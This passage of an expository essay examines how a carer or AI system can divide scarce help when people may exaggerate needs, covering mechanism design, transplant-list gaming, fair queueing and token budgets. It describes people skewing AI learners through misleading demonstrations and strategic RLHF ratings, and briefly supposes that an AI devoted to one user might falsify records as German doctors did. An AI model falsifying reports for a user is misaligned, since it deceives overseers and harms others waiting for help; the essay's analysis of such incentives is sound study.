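- **One decision and no payments.** If money meant the same to everybody, the carer could charge whoever gets the visit for what the others lose by it, and nobody would gain by exaggerating. Budgets of an artificial currency are another way out when the same people ask again and again.

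Charging people is the usual solution, but it favours the rich. Elokda and colleagues recall that the economist William Vickrey devised congestion pricing for the New York subway in 1952. Manhattan began charging drivers only in January 2025, after decades of objections, partly over the effect on poorer people, and the peak charge was $9 instead of the proposed $15.

*Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) reports that the theorem's result largely holds even under much tighter limits on people's preferences. If some people may be almost indifferent between their first and second choices, no strategy-proof rule that avoids waste can be much more decisive than a random dictatorship with equal odds.

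It is easier to design a rule that doesn't reward lying when people's preferences are simple. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that how much a person likes an outcome is a weighted sum of its features. An AI can then take a separate vote on every choice it will face, and nobody gains by lying. The votes count only which side each person is on, because counting how much they care would reward exaggeration.

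This protection also means that three people with a slight preference outvote one person whose life depends on the opposite choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from a random dictatorship, which is one of these voting rules, has no upper limit in the worst case. They also tested it on people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and runaway trolleys. It lost only a limited part of the possible benefit there, because those data contained no small group with very strong preferences opposed by a majority that cared little. A service for sick and lonely people probably would contain such a group.

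### One AI with several principals

A principal is a person on whose behalf an AI system acts. In an assistance game, an AI helps one principal and learns what that person wants by watching what they do, so the principal has good reason to teach it well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) examines an AI that learns from several people and then tries to maximise the sum of their benefits, which gives each person a reason to mislead it.

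In Fickinger and colleagues' version of the problem, each person shows the AI what they like by doing a task, and the AI works out from all the demonstrations how to behave. The demonstrations act like votes, so a theorem that Gibbard published in 1978 applies. It implies that the only procedures nobody can manipulate are lotteries between two kinds of rule, those that allow only two outcomes and those that let one person choose. Fickinger and colleagues consider neither kind acceptable.

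They also worked out how one person can skew the result. A common learning method makes the AI's behaviour match the average of the demonstrations. Suppose a household robot has an hour to divide between the kitchen and the garden. Ana spends 20 minutes of her demonstration in the kitchen, and Ben wants the robot to spend 40 minutes there. If Ben shows 40, the average is 30. If he shows 60, the average is 40, exactly what he wants. The general formula is

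what to show = (number of people × what you want) − the sum of what the others show

If the answer is impossible, such as 70 minutes out of an hour, the best lie is the closest possible one. Ben has to know what Ana showed, but the calculation is easy. Fickinger and colleagues proved that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration quickly even in complicated tasks, so an AI's designers can't rely on cheating being difficult.

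Ana can do the same sum. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when everybody tries to skew an average. An outcome is stable when nobody can gain by changing only their own report. If everyone wants something different, all but at most one person in a stable outcome exaggerates as far as the rules allow.

For example, three residents want their shared sitting room at 19, 21 and 24 degrees, and an AI sets the temperature to the average of their requests, each of which must be between 15 and 25. Honest requests would average 21.3. In the stable outcome, they ask for 15, 23 and 25, and the room is set to 21. Even the middle resident, who gets the 21 degrees she wants, has to ask for 23 to get it.

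An AI that used the middle request instead of the average would also set the room to 21, and none of the three would gain by exaggerating, because asking for 25 instead of 24 does not move the middle. This works well for a single shared setting, but if the AI took a separate middle value for each person's hours of home help, the hours would not generally add up to ten.

### Learning from choices that have consequences

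Fickinger and colleagues propose that the AI learn from choices that matter to the person making them. They contrast this with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from messages on Twitter in 2016. In under a day, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks, with no consequences for themselves. The researchers think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts.

In their model, a person's payoff is

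β × the value of their own choice + the value of what the AI then does

where β (beta) is how much the person's own choice matters compared with the AI's later action. If values are whole numbers no larger than M, lying never pays when β is greater than M. If values can be fractions, β has to be greater than M/γ, where γ (gamma) is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and a worse one.

The reason is clearest when each person makes a single choice. A false choice loses the person at least γ, weighted by β, and the AI's action can bring at most M in return. If values go up to 10 (M) and the smallest gap is 2 (γ), then β must be above 5, so people's own choices have to matter more than five times as much as the AI's later action.

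Weaker consequences still reduce the incentive to vote dishonestly. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people voting on three options, where the option with the most votes wins and a lottery settles ties. Each person's values for the options add up to 1. When voting has no direct consequences, one third of all possible sets of values give a person some reason to vote dishonestly. When β is 1, the share falls to one ninth.

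Suppose you value three options at 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, and the other two people vote for your second and third choices. An honest vote makes a three-way tie, which is worth 0.33 to you on average. Voting for your second choice makes it win, which is worth 0.40, so you lie. If you also get the option you voted for, honesty brings 0.55 + 0.33 = 0.88 and lying brings 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80, so you tell the truth. But somebody with values of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 would still lie, because their second option is worth almost as much to them as their first.

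The model explains why consequences keep people honest, but only when β is large, which will seldom be true for an AI carer. One demonstration might guide what the AI does for years, which makes β very small. According to an earlier version of the paper (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), the AI can raise β by asking for more demonstrations, and β falls the more often the AI then acts. In a small simulated world, the misleading person became honest only when β was above about 100. A choice that requires people to give something up can also shut out those who need help badly, as a long application form can.

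### Ratings that train chatbots

Later research has mostly dealt with raters who compare pairs of replies for a company training a chatbot. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the field, describes these raters as becoming strategic agents once they understand how the company combines their answers.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two existing training methods are not strategy-proof, meaning that a rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. With one of these methods, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In the paper's example, a rater who strongly disagrees with everyone else changes the whole result by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

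They also proved that a strategy-proof method, which gives raters no reason to lie, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit, where k is the number of raters. With four raters, that is a quarter. Their remedy estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the middle value for each feature, much as in the room temperature example. It is approximately strategy-proof, provided the AI can adjust each feature independently.

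Wojtowicz and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary training. If raters always choose the reply they like better, the trained model behaves on average as if it picked a rater at random for each question, and nobody gains by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that raters sometimes choose the reply they like less, so the training method estimates how much they care from how consistently they choose. Exaggeration becomes possible again once the method is used to measure intensity, because a rater can fake strong feelings by being unusually consistent.

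### Which facts each principle depends on

Some moral principles for deciding who comes first are easier to abuse than others. Each depends on some fact about the people who want help, and somebody usually controls that fact.

| Principle | Fact the carer needs | Who can change or misstate it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares or a lottery | Who is taking part | Anyone who can sign up twice |
| Order of arrival | When each person asked | People with free time, or an AI that asks for them |
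| Sickest first | How ill each person is now | The patient, and the doctor who chooses the treatment |
| Priority to the worse off | How well each person's life is going | Mostly the person |
| Greatest total benefit | How much an hour of help would do | The person, or a professional who speaks for them |
| Most lives or years saved | Chances of survival with and without treatment | The doctor |
| Youngest first | Date of birth | Hardly anyone, where the state registers births |
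| Social usefulness | The person's work | The person and the employer |

The facts that are hardest to fake tend to be the least useful for judging need. A carer can easily check people's dates of birth, but can't use them to find out who has missed lunch.

People also have reason to lie in different ways under different principles. If the carer raises the welfare of the worst off first, Dev gets 2.09 hours when he reports his true welfare score of 7, but 4 hours when he reports a score of 1. His lie cuts Chloe's time from 2.55 hours to 1.4 and Ben's from 1.36 to 0.6, and the total gain falls from 15.3 points to 12.6.

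Ben can cheat under the same rule by claiming that help hardly works for him. If he says that an hour gains him 1 point instead of 3, the carer needs more hours to keep him level with the others, and his share rises from 1.36 hours to 3. A carer that maximises total benefit would punish that lie but reward the opposite one. Dev could claim that each hour gains him 4 points, and he would then get 4 hours while Ana got none.

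### Heart transplants in the United States

American heart transplants show what can happen when priority depends on something doctors control. In October 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, replaced three levels of urgency with six. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* (James and Smith, 2024) explains that a patient's level depended heavily on the treatment they were receiving.

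Patients on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, went to status 1, the top level. Those with a balloon pump, a temporary device inside the main artery, could go to status 2 if measurements showed their heart was failing badly enough. Stable patients with a long-term implanted pump went down to status 4. The table, based on studies that James and Smith review, shows the support that transplant patients had before and after the change.

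| Support before the transplant | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Any temporary device | 13.5% | 44.5% |
| Balloon pump | 7.0% | 24.9% |
| ECMO | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Long-term implanted pump | 41.8% | 21.2% |

These figures don't prove that doctors changed their treatment to gain priority, because moving patients with balloon pumps to the front gives them more of the hearts even if doctors treat everyone as before. Data on all patients with severe heart failure, whether or not they got a heart, are more informative.

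A study in *JAMA Cardiology* (abstract hosted by Stanford Health Care) compared American transplant centres with other cardiac units before and after the heart allocation rules changed. In the year after the change, the odds that such a patient would receive a temporary device roughly doubled at transplant centres, after adjustment for other differences. At the other units, the share stayed about the same, at 24.5% before and 24.1% after. The study was small, with only 136 admissions at the other units, but the difference is hard to explain without the new rules. *The Impact of the New Heart Allocation Policy* (Chung, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) likewise found that centres listed more patients with ECMO and balloon pumps than expected, and fewer on drugs that strengthen the heartbeat.

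Some patients had conditions for which these devices generally do little good, such as a heart muscle too stiff to fill properly. Most joined the list at the fourth level and tended to be at the second when they got their transplant. According to *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients*, they seem to have moved up by getting balloon pumps, not through the exceptions meant for them.

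Some evidence also counts against calling this gaming. In one study that James and Smith describe, patients with balloon pumps had similar characteristics before and after the change, so doctors had not simply started putting pumps into healthier people. In another, however, patients who reached status 2 with a balloon pump died or deteriorated at about the same rate as patients on high-dose drugs at status 3. Doctors probably did respond to the rules, mostly by choosing the higher-priority treatment for people who were seriously ill either way. A doctor who refused would have let their own patients fall behind, just as Ana would by reporting an honest 9.

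This case also shows the limits of relying on choices that carry a burden. A balloon pump is an invasive treatment with real risks, so it is a far heavier burden than sending another message. But getting one may bring the patient a heart, and few burdens are large enough to outweigh that.

Hospitals can also request an exception for a patient who doesn't meet the criteria for a higher level. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) examined 21,596 requests for 8,269 adults who joined the list between October 2018 and the end of 2023. Review boards approved 96.9% of the requests. Patients moved up immediately, typically three days before the board received the paperwork.

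A quarter of these patients, 2,087 people, had a new heart before the board received the request. The board later refused the requests for 115 of them. If those 115 patients had been listed at their proper status, their hearts could have gone first to any of 7,381 other candidates, of whom 117 died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks.

Some exceptions are deserved. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* compared them with ordinary listings among 17,116 patients. Patients with a status 2 exception had better heart function than those who met the usual criteria, but patients with a status 3 exception had worse heart function.

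The OPTN corrected the rule on balloon pumps in December 2023. The aim, according to its notice *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023), was to match status 2 more closely to medical urgency. Under the proposal, doctors had to show that drugs had failed before a balloon pump or a similar device could earn status 2, with separate criteria for emergencies. To keep the status, they had to show that the patient could not manage without the device. The proposal covered similar devices because the OPTN also wanted to stop doctors from simply switching from the balloon pump to another device.

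Ahn and colleagues recommend that boards review exceptions before patients move up. When the liver system set up a national board that did this in 2019, approval rates fell and deaths on the waiting list did not rise. Ahn and colleagues also suggest using a risk score that does not depend on which treatment the doctor chose. The 2018 system may still be better than the old one, despite its faults. James and Smith report that the median wait for a heart fell from 242 days to 78, though a larger supply of donors probably helped.

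### False dialysis records in Germany

In 2012 investigators began to uncover falsified records at several German liver transplant centres, including those in Göttingen and Leipzig. A patient's place on the waiting list depended on a score calculated from blood tests, and dialysis raised the score because it indicates kidney failure. Some doctors reported dialysis that had never taken place, including for 37 patients in Leipzig.

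The allocation system relied on what the hospital reported, so even a blood test, which seems much more objective than a person's own account of how ill they feel, could be misreported. Wanting to save their own patient would have been enough motive for the doctors, without greed or any dislike of the patients they pushed down the list. An AI devoted to a single user could have the same motive.

Germany then required several doctors to approve each listing, including one from outside the transplant team, and introduced unannounced inspections. In 2013 parliament made it a crime to falsify data for the waiting list. The courts nevertheless acquitted a Göttingen surgeon whom prosecutors had charged with attempted manslaughter. The number of deceased organ donors fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013. It had been falling before the scandal, but lost trust probably made the decline worse, which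 also harmed patients at honest hospitals.

### Vulnerability scores in homelessness services

Many American cities have ranked homeless people for housing with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which asks about health, drug use, violence and other risks. In its second version, a single adult could score up to 17, and a score of 8 or more pointed towards long-term supportive housing. The score came almost entirely from people's own answers, so anyone who learned which answers raised the score could gain by exaggerating, and a caseworker who wanted to help a client had a reason to coach them.

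We lack good figures on how often this happened, so the evidence of gaming is much weaker than for hearts or livers. Many people probably understated their needs instead. Somebody who has just met the interviewer may not want to admit to an addiction or describe a rape, and each answer they hold back lowers their score. A service that marked everyone down to correct for exaggeration would lower these people's scores further, when they are already too low.

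OrgCode, a consultancy that helped design the questionnaire, announced in late 2020 that it would phase out the tool after criticism that included evidence of racial bias. That year, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, switched to a tool that estimates people's risk mainly from public records, such as hospital visits and time in jail. People can exaggerate an interview answer more easily than a hospital record. But someone who has stayed out of hospital and jail will have few such records, however badly they are doing.

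## Caps and budgets that make exaggeration pointless

Checking what people say takes time, and some needs leave no record to check. A carer can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a rule under which bigger requests don't bring bigger shares. It might cap what anybody can get, or give people a limited budget of urgent requests, so that using one on an exaggerated need leaves them fewer for later.

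### Raising every share together

Max-min fairness means raising everyone's share equally, stopping for each person once their request is met, until the supply runs out. The carer has ten hours of home help. Ana and Ben ask for 4 hours each, Chloe for 1 and Dev for 10. The division goes like this:

- The carer gives each of the four an hour. Chloe now has all she asked for.
- Six hours are left, and Ana, Ben and Dev still want more. Two further hours each use up the supply.
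- Chloe ends up with 1 hour, and the others with 3 each.

In effect there is a cap of 3 hours, and everybody gets either their request or the cap, whichever is smaller.

Suppose Dev now asks for 30 hours. The steps are exactly the same, so he still gets 3. If the carer divided the hours in proportion to requests, his share would rise from 5.26 hours to 7.69, while Ana's and Ben's would fall from 2.11 to 1.03. (Dev can use only 4 hours, so he needn't go that far. Under proportional division, an honest request for 4 gets him 3.08 hours, and a request for 6 gets him exactly 4.)

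### Why asking for more gains nothing

Economists call this the uniform rule. Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that it is strategy-proof when each person cares only about their own share and likes it less the further it is above or below their ideal amount. Sprumont was thinking of partners splitting a fixed amount of work, each of whom wants some but not too much.

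No one can gain by lying about how much help they want. Chloe gets what she asks for, so she can't do better than asking for her ideal amount. Dev wants more than the cap, which is 3 hours. If he asks for even more, he still gets 3 hours, because the other people's requests determine the cap. If he asks for less than 3 hours, he gets less.

Sprumont also proved that the uniform rule is the only strategy-proof rule that treats people alike and never gives anyone more than they want while others go short. For example, if all four people ask for all ten hours, treating them alike means giving them 2.5 each. Suppose Chloe then changes her request to 1. More than 1 would be wasted on her, and if she got less, someone who wanted 1 hour might do better by asking for ten. So she gets 1, and the other three split the remaining nine hours equally. Changing the requests one at a time in this way eventually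 determines the whole division.

Hylland's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes people may have any preferences at all. The protection weakens when people care about each other. If Ana wanted to help Ben, she could misreport her need as only 2 hours, which would raise the cap for Ben and Dev to 3.5 hours, but this misreport is little cause for concern.

Few people would study a rule closely enough to find every way of cheating it, so strategy-proofness may be stricter than necessary. In *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule*, Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2024) weakened it to require that no profitable lie be obvious, meaning that every possible result of the lie beats some possible result of honesty. They also required the rule to waste nothing, to give an equal share to anyone who wants exactly that, and to keep the other shares unchanged if someone leaves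 with theirs. The uniform rule is still the only one that meets all these conditions.

A service that offers several kinds of help, such as cleaning and transport, can apply the uniform rule to each kind separately. According to *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (2025), this remains strategy-proof, and no other strategy-proof rule is better for some people without being worse for others.

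Real services often have limits on how they may combine people's shares. *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* (Chen, 2026) gives an example in which four partners divide 100 shares in a business and no two of them may hold more than 66 together. They would ideally hold 10, 15, 35 and 40. The generalised rule starts everyone at 25 and moves them towards their ideals, keeping the smallest movement as large as possible. Each partner can move by 8, so they end up with 17, 17, 33 and 33. For groups of two to six people, Chen proved that this is the only efficient, even-handed and strategy-proof rule, provided the limits treat everyone the same and satisfy some mathematical conditions. It is not yet known whether this holds for larger groups without an extra condition.

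### What a cap leaves out

The hours each person gets do not depend on urgency. Ana's welfare without help is 2 and Dev's is 7, yet both get 3 hours. The group gains 17 points in total, and Ana ends the week at 5. A carer that knew the facts and used a threshold of 6 would raise the total gain to 20 points and Ana's welfare to 6.

The rule helps even less when there is only one nurse's visit and all four people want it. Nobody can use a quarter of a visit, so the carer has to go back to drawing lots.

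The carer could raise Ana's share twice as fast as the others'. Ana would then get 4 hours, Ben and Dev 2.5 each, and Chloe 1. Nobody could gain by asking for more hours, but Dev would have a reason to exaggerate his case for getting the faster rate too.

The cap also doesn't correct for people who ask for too little. Chloe can use 4 hours but asks for 1. If she asked for 4, all four people would get 2.5 hours each, so she loses an hour and a half by asking for less than she can use.

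The proof also depends on people having an ideal amount, which they seldom do with money. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies creditors who each have a true entitlement but would always like more. If they can exaggerate without penalty, they inflate their claims under every standard rule, including max-min. The paper cites a 2012 result by Ashlagi and others for people who can claim without penalty up to the same limit. Under a broad class of rules, every stable outcome gives each person an equal share of the money, or the limit if that is smaller, so the choice among those rules doesn't affect what people receive.

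Courts discourage exaggerated claims by making claims costly to support, and false ones costlier. Zumer and colleagues show that under max-min this can't reliably keep people honest if proving a true claim costs anything. An honest creditor won't pay to prove the part of a claim above the cap, because it brings in nothing. Below the cap, each extra pound claimed brings in a full pound, so only a cost of at least a pound deters a liar from claiming it.

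An old rule from the Talmud does better for two creditors. Suppose £100 is available, and one person claims all of it while the other claims £40. The second person doesn't contest the other £60, so that goes to the first person. They split the disputed £40 equally, which leaves them with £80 and £20. Each extra pound claimed brings in 50p, so both stay honest if supporting a true pound costs at most 50p and supporting a false one costs at least 50p. When the rule is generalised to four people, supporting a true pound must cost at most 25p and supporting a false one at least 75p.

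### Second accounts

Dev can gain more by opening a second account and asking for 10 hours on each than by asking for 30 hours on one. The carer now sees five people. Chloe gets her hour and the other four accounts get 2.25 hours each, so Dev gets 4.5 hours from his two. Ana and Ben each lose three quarters of an hour to the fake account. With ten accounts, Dev would get about 7.7 hours, and Chloe would get less than the hour she asked for.

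Proportional division has the opposite weakness. Dev gets 5.26 hours whether he makes one request for 10 hours or two requests for 5, so splitting his request doesn't help him, but he can get more by asking for more. The table also includes an equal-loss rule, which subtracts the same number of hours from every request and gives nothing to anyone who asked for less than that.

| Rule | Dev asks for 4 | Dev asks for 10 | Dev asks for 30 | Two accounts ask for 5 each |
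|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Proportional | 3.08 | 5.26 | 7.69 | 5.26 |
| Equal losses | 3.25 | 7.33 | 10 | 6 |

Zumer and colleagues trace this to a 1982 proof by O'Neill. Given a few basic requirements, such as treating equal claims alike, proportional division is the only rule under which people never gain or lose by splitting a claim or pooling several. Max-min rewards splitting and discourages pooling, while equal losses does the reverse.

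*Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (Schlegel, 2026) describes a continuous family of rules that runs from max-min through proportional division to equal losses. People can't gain by merging their claims under any rule on the max-min side of proportional division, and they can't gain by splitting them under any rule on the other side. Only proportional division prevents both, so a carer can't fix max-min by blending in a little of another rule from this family.

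The practical answer is to limit each person to one account. A home-help service that visits its clients can do this fairly easily, because staff will notice if two accounts lead to the same home, but a chatbot that requires only an email address can't. Identity checks also exclude some people who should get help, such as a man who lost his papers when he lost his flat.

### Greedy senders and busy servers

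Computer engineers faced the problem Dev poses long before anybody asked an AI for help. A network switch receives packets of data from many computers and passes them on. If it serves packets in order of arrival, a computer that floods it with packets gets most of the line's capacity, and computers that send fewer have to wait.

*On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (Nagle, 1985) considers a switch that never runs out of memory. Such a switch never has to discard packets for lack of space, so the engineer only has to decide the order in which to send them. Nagle proposed a separate queue for each sending computer, with the switch taking one packet from each in turn. A computer that sends too many packets then mostly lengthens its own queue.

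Packets differ in size, however, so a computer that sent long ones would still get more of the line. Demers, Keshav and Shenker removed this advantage in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* (1989). Their switch calculates when each packet would finish if the queues took turns sending one bit each, then sends whole packets in that order. This protects everyone from badly behaved senders and shortens delays for people who use less than their share.

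They had to decide who counts as one user, which is the same problem that second accounts raise. They treated each pair of sender and receiver as a user, and acknowledged that a malicious sender could take more of the line by sending packets to many receivers.

Language models made sharing harder because nobody knows in advance how long a reply will be. In 2024 Ying Sheng and others introduced the Virtual Token Counter, a scheduler for servers that run language models. It counts the text each client has sent and received, weighting the model's output more heavily because it takes more work to produce. When there is room for another request, the scheduler takes one from the waiting client with the lowest count. Sending a hundred requests at once therefore doesn't get a client a hundred times the service. The scheduler also keeps the servers busy, whereas a fixed limit on requests per minute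 can leave them idle while people wait.

When a client comes back after a break with a low count, the scheduler raises it to the lowest count among active clients, so nobody can use little for a week and then take over the machines.

Later schedulers have refined what counts as service. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, and a server can reuse its earlier work on that text. A 2025 scheduler by Shiyi Cao and others groups such requests to save computing time, while limiting how far any client can fall behind. Equinox, from the same year, also considers how long people wait.

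These systems share computing power sensibly among customers who all want plenty of it. But they would give a man who wants forty limericks the same priority as a woman asking whether her baby's rash is dangerous, because they count only how much work each person has caused.

### Rules with a memory

Applying max-min separately each day can produce very unequal totals. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) gives an example in which three people each contribute 1 unit a day to a shared pool for three days. Two of them want 2 units every day. The third wants nothing on the first two days and 6 units on the last.

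| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two people, each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Third person | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Nobody could have gained by lying, but the third person got a quarter as much as the others, even though each of the three wanted 6 units in total and she had lent out two days' contributions.

Zahedi and Freeman propose that people who lend should get priority in recovering what they lent. In the example, the third person would get all 3 units on the last day, and everyone would end with 3. But they prove that no rule can give lenders this priority while also avoiding waste, treating people alike and being strategy-proof. When today's report affects tomorrow's share, someone may gain tomorrow by lying today. Their own mechanism, LendRecoup, gives a weaker guarantee that a person who thinks only about the current day has no reason to lie.

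That seems a good trade-off for home help, because a person can exploit the remaining loophole only by foreseeing what everyone will ask for in the coming weeks, while the person who waited her turn is harmed whether or not anyone cheats.

### A budget of urgent requests

Memory can also help with urgency, which max-min leaves out. Suppose Ana and Ben share one slot a day with a carer. Each day, each of them has a one in two chance of needing it urgently, regardless of the other's need or what happened on earlier days. The slot is worth 5 points to someone who needs it urgently and 1 point otherwise.

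| Who is urgent | How often | Total value with a lottery | Total value with perfect targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 day in 4 | 5 | 5 |
| One of them | 1 day in 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Neither | 1 day in 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average day** | | **3** | **4** |

A lottery therefore gives each of them 1.5 points a day on average, and perfect targeting gives each of them 2. All the difference comes from days when only one of them has an urgent need. If the carer asks who has an urgent need, both will say they do, and the carer will have to choose by lottery again.

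Now suppose each of them has one token to last two days. If only one of them bids, that person gets the slot, and if both bid, a coin toss decides. Only the winner gives up their token.

If Ben's need isn't urgent on the first day, he should wait whether or not Ana bids. If she doesn't bid, he can take a slot worth 1 point to him, but she will then take the next one. If he waits instead, both will bid tomorrow, and he will have an even chance of a slot worth 3 points on average, or 1.5. If Ana does bid, waiting guarantees him tomorrow's slot, worth 3 on average, while bidding against her brings an average of 2. By the same calculation, he should bid when his need is urgent.

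Elokda and colleagues give a version of this example with drivers and fast lanes. They calculate that being honest on the first day is best, whatever others do, if an urgent slot is worth more than three times an ordinary one. In the example here it is worth five times as much, which is above that threshold.

Under this scheme, Ana and Ben each get 1.69 points a day, or 1.75 if the carer draws lots for a slot that nobody bids on. They get less than 2 mainly because a token left on the last day has no other use, so whoever holds one bids it even if their need isn't urgent.

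A longer period reduces this waste. In a scheme that the economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein published in 2007, Ana and Ben would each have to declare an urgent need on exactly 50 days out of 100. Anyone who used a declaration on an ordinary day would have one fewer for an urgent day. The number of truly urgent days will typically differ from 50 by about four, so people have to mislabel a few days, but this matters less as the period grows. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that, with enough repetitions, being as honest as the budget allows comes arbitrarily close to being each person's best response when the others are honest.

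But the carer has to know in advance how often each person will urgently need help. If Ben urgently needs help only one day in ten, an allowance of 50 urgent claims over 100 days lets him make 40 false ones.

### Karma tokens

Elokda and colleagues recommend a version that doesn't need this knowledge and can run indefinitely. Everyone starts with the same number of tokens, called karma. People bid tokens for help, the highest bidders get it and pay their bids, and the carer then shares the payments out among everyone. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 10 tokens, and she bids 4 while he bids 1. Ana gets the slot and pays 4 tokens, of which 2 come back to her and 2 go to Ben. She now has 8 and he has 12, which puts him in a stronger position the next time he needs help. When they bid, both therefore have to consider their own future requests as well as the other's bid.

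Elokda and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this leads to the division that maximises Nash welfare, which is the product of each person's long-run gains compared with getting no help. Because the gains are multiplied, it is pointless for anyone to exaggerate all their needs by the same factor. If Ben says that everything matters ten times as much to him, the product becomes ten times larger for every possible division, so the best division stays the same.

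The proof assumes that there are many people, so that nobody's bid moves the price, and that they plan for the distant future. It also assumes that each person's urgency varies independently from one day to the next. Finally, it needs a balance condition, which holds, for instance, when help is so scarce that people get it only when their need is most urgent.

Without such conditions, prices might never settle. For example, if most clients want the nurse more than the cleaner and a few want only the cleaner, the cleaner may cost so little that those few keep collecting more tokens than they spend.

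Feeding America, a network of American food banks, provides encouraging evidence. Its members bid for donated food with a currency called shares, and each day's payments go back to the food banks in proportion to how many clients they serve. Elokda and colleagues report that the food banks trust the system, and that donations have moved much more freely since it began. On most days the food banks spend only a small part of their shares, saving the rest for times when other donations are scarce, as the theory suggests they should. But these results may not carry over to people who have just come out of hospital, because food banks have staff who can watch the prices.

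### How much a budget can guarantee

Blanchard and Jaillet (2024) show in *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* that under the best rules without money, the average daily loss compared with perfect targeting shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of days. A hundred times as many days reduces that loss to a tenth or less.

The loss can shrink as fast as 1/T, apart from a slowly growing factor, when people's needs are often equally urgent, because on those days the carer can favour whoever is owed something without reducing the total benefit. Ana's and Ben's needs are equally urgent on half of all days, so this faster rate seems to apply to them, and a hundred times as many days would reduce the loss to roughly a hundredth. This result also assumes that the carer knows how each person's needs tend to vary when setting up the rule, and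 that everybody plays their best strategy.

Other people may be less sensible, or even spiteful. Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Online Resource Sharing*, calculated how much one person can secure in a token auction whatever the others do. The person's ideal is to get their fair share of the slots on exactly the days they value most. Earlier work had guaranteed half of this ideal. They raised the guarantee to 2 − √2, or about 59%, over a long enough period, and nobody can be sure of more than about 63%.

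The new strategy is to bid unpredictably. If Ana always bid 1 token when her need was urgent, a rival could always bid slightly more. Instead, she bids a random amount between 0 and about 2.4 tokens each time, so a rival who wants to be sure of beating her has to bid near the top of that range and runs out of tokens sooner.

The guarantee is more useful when urgency is rare. In the two-person example, Ana would ideally get the slot on all her urgent days, for 2.5 points a day. She can secure 59% of that, or 1.46, which is slightly less than the 1.5 she would get from a plain lottery. If ten people share the slot and each has an urgent need one day in ten, her ideal is 0.5 points a day. She can secure 0.29 of that, compared with 0.14 from a lottery.

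Lin and colleagues also assume that each day's value is independent of the day before. This suits their example of scientists sharing a computer cluster. It suits illness much less, because someone with pneumonia on Monday will probably still have it on Tuesday. They cite an earlier mechanism that offers some guarantees when needs last, but those guarantees depend on how the needs vary.

### Chronic illness, house fires and bad planning

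Budgets let people show which of their own days are worst, but not whose life is worse. Suppose there is one visit a day to give. It is always worth 5 points to Ana, because she can't get out of bed without it, and 1 point to Ben. Ana can't save her tokens for a bad day because all her days are equally bad. With equal budgets, she and Ben each get half the visits, for an average of 3 points a day, when giving them all to Ana would produce 5.

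This follows from ignoring the scale of people's reports. A system that ignores Ben's false claim that everything matters ten times as much to him will also ignore the same claim from Ana when it is true. Elokda and colleagues defend the principle for roads, where they see no reason to let somebody who is always in a hurry always overtake everyone else, but there is a reason to keep giving priority to someone who is always ill.

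The carer could give Ana a larger income of tokens. With four times Ben's income, she would get four fifths of the visits, and the total would rise to 4.2 points a day. But somebody would have to decide who deserves a larger income, and Dev will ask for one too. Feeding America can base this decision on roughly how many people each food bank serves, which it already knows. A home-care service would have to assess people's long-term needs, but it could do so once or twice a year instead of every time they ask for help.

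A sudden disaster is harder still. If Ben's flat burns down, he may need help every day for three weeks. Someone who has asked for little over the past year could cover this with saved units, like the person who lent out two days' units in Zahedi and Freeman's example. If the fire happens in Ben's first week, though, he has none saved. Under their credit system he could borrow units that others didn't want, but his guaranteed share would then be smaller until he had returned them, probably while he was still looking for somewhere to live.

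People usually handle such risks with insurance rather than savings. The carer could reserve one hour in ten for emergencies and charge no tokens for it. Everyone would then have a reason to call their problem an emergency, so the carer would need to check these claims. There should be far fewer of them than ordinary requests. A flood that hits the whole town would overwhelm the reserve. Everybody would then bid all their tokens, and the help would go to whoever happened to have the most that week.

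People who plan badly can run out of tokens. Someone with a fixed budget of 50 who spends one a day has none left after 50 days, and Elokda and colleagues criticise fixed budgets for allowing no recovery from such mistakes. Karma lets people recover because they keep receiving tokens. Suppose a hundred people share ten visits a day at a steady price. Each day's payments are divided equally among them, so everyone receives a tenth of the price of a visit, and a person who has spent everything can afford another after about ten days. That wait is a mild penalty for wasting a visit on a tidy kitchen, but it is far too harsh for a diabetic man whose insulin will run out before it ends.

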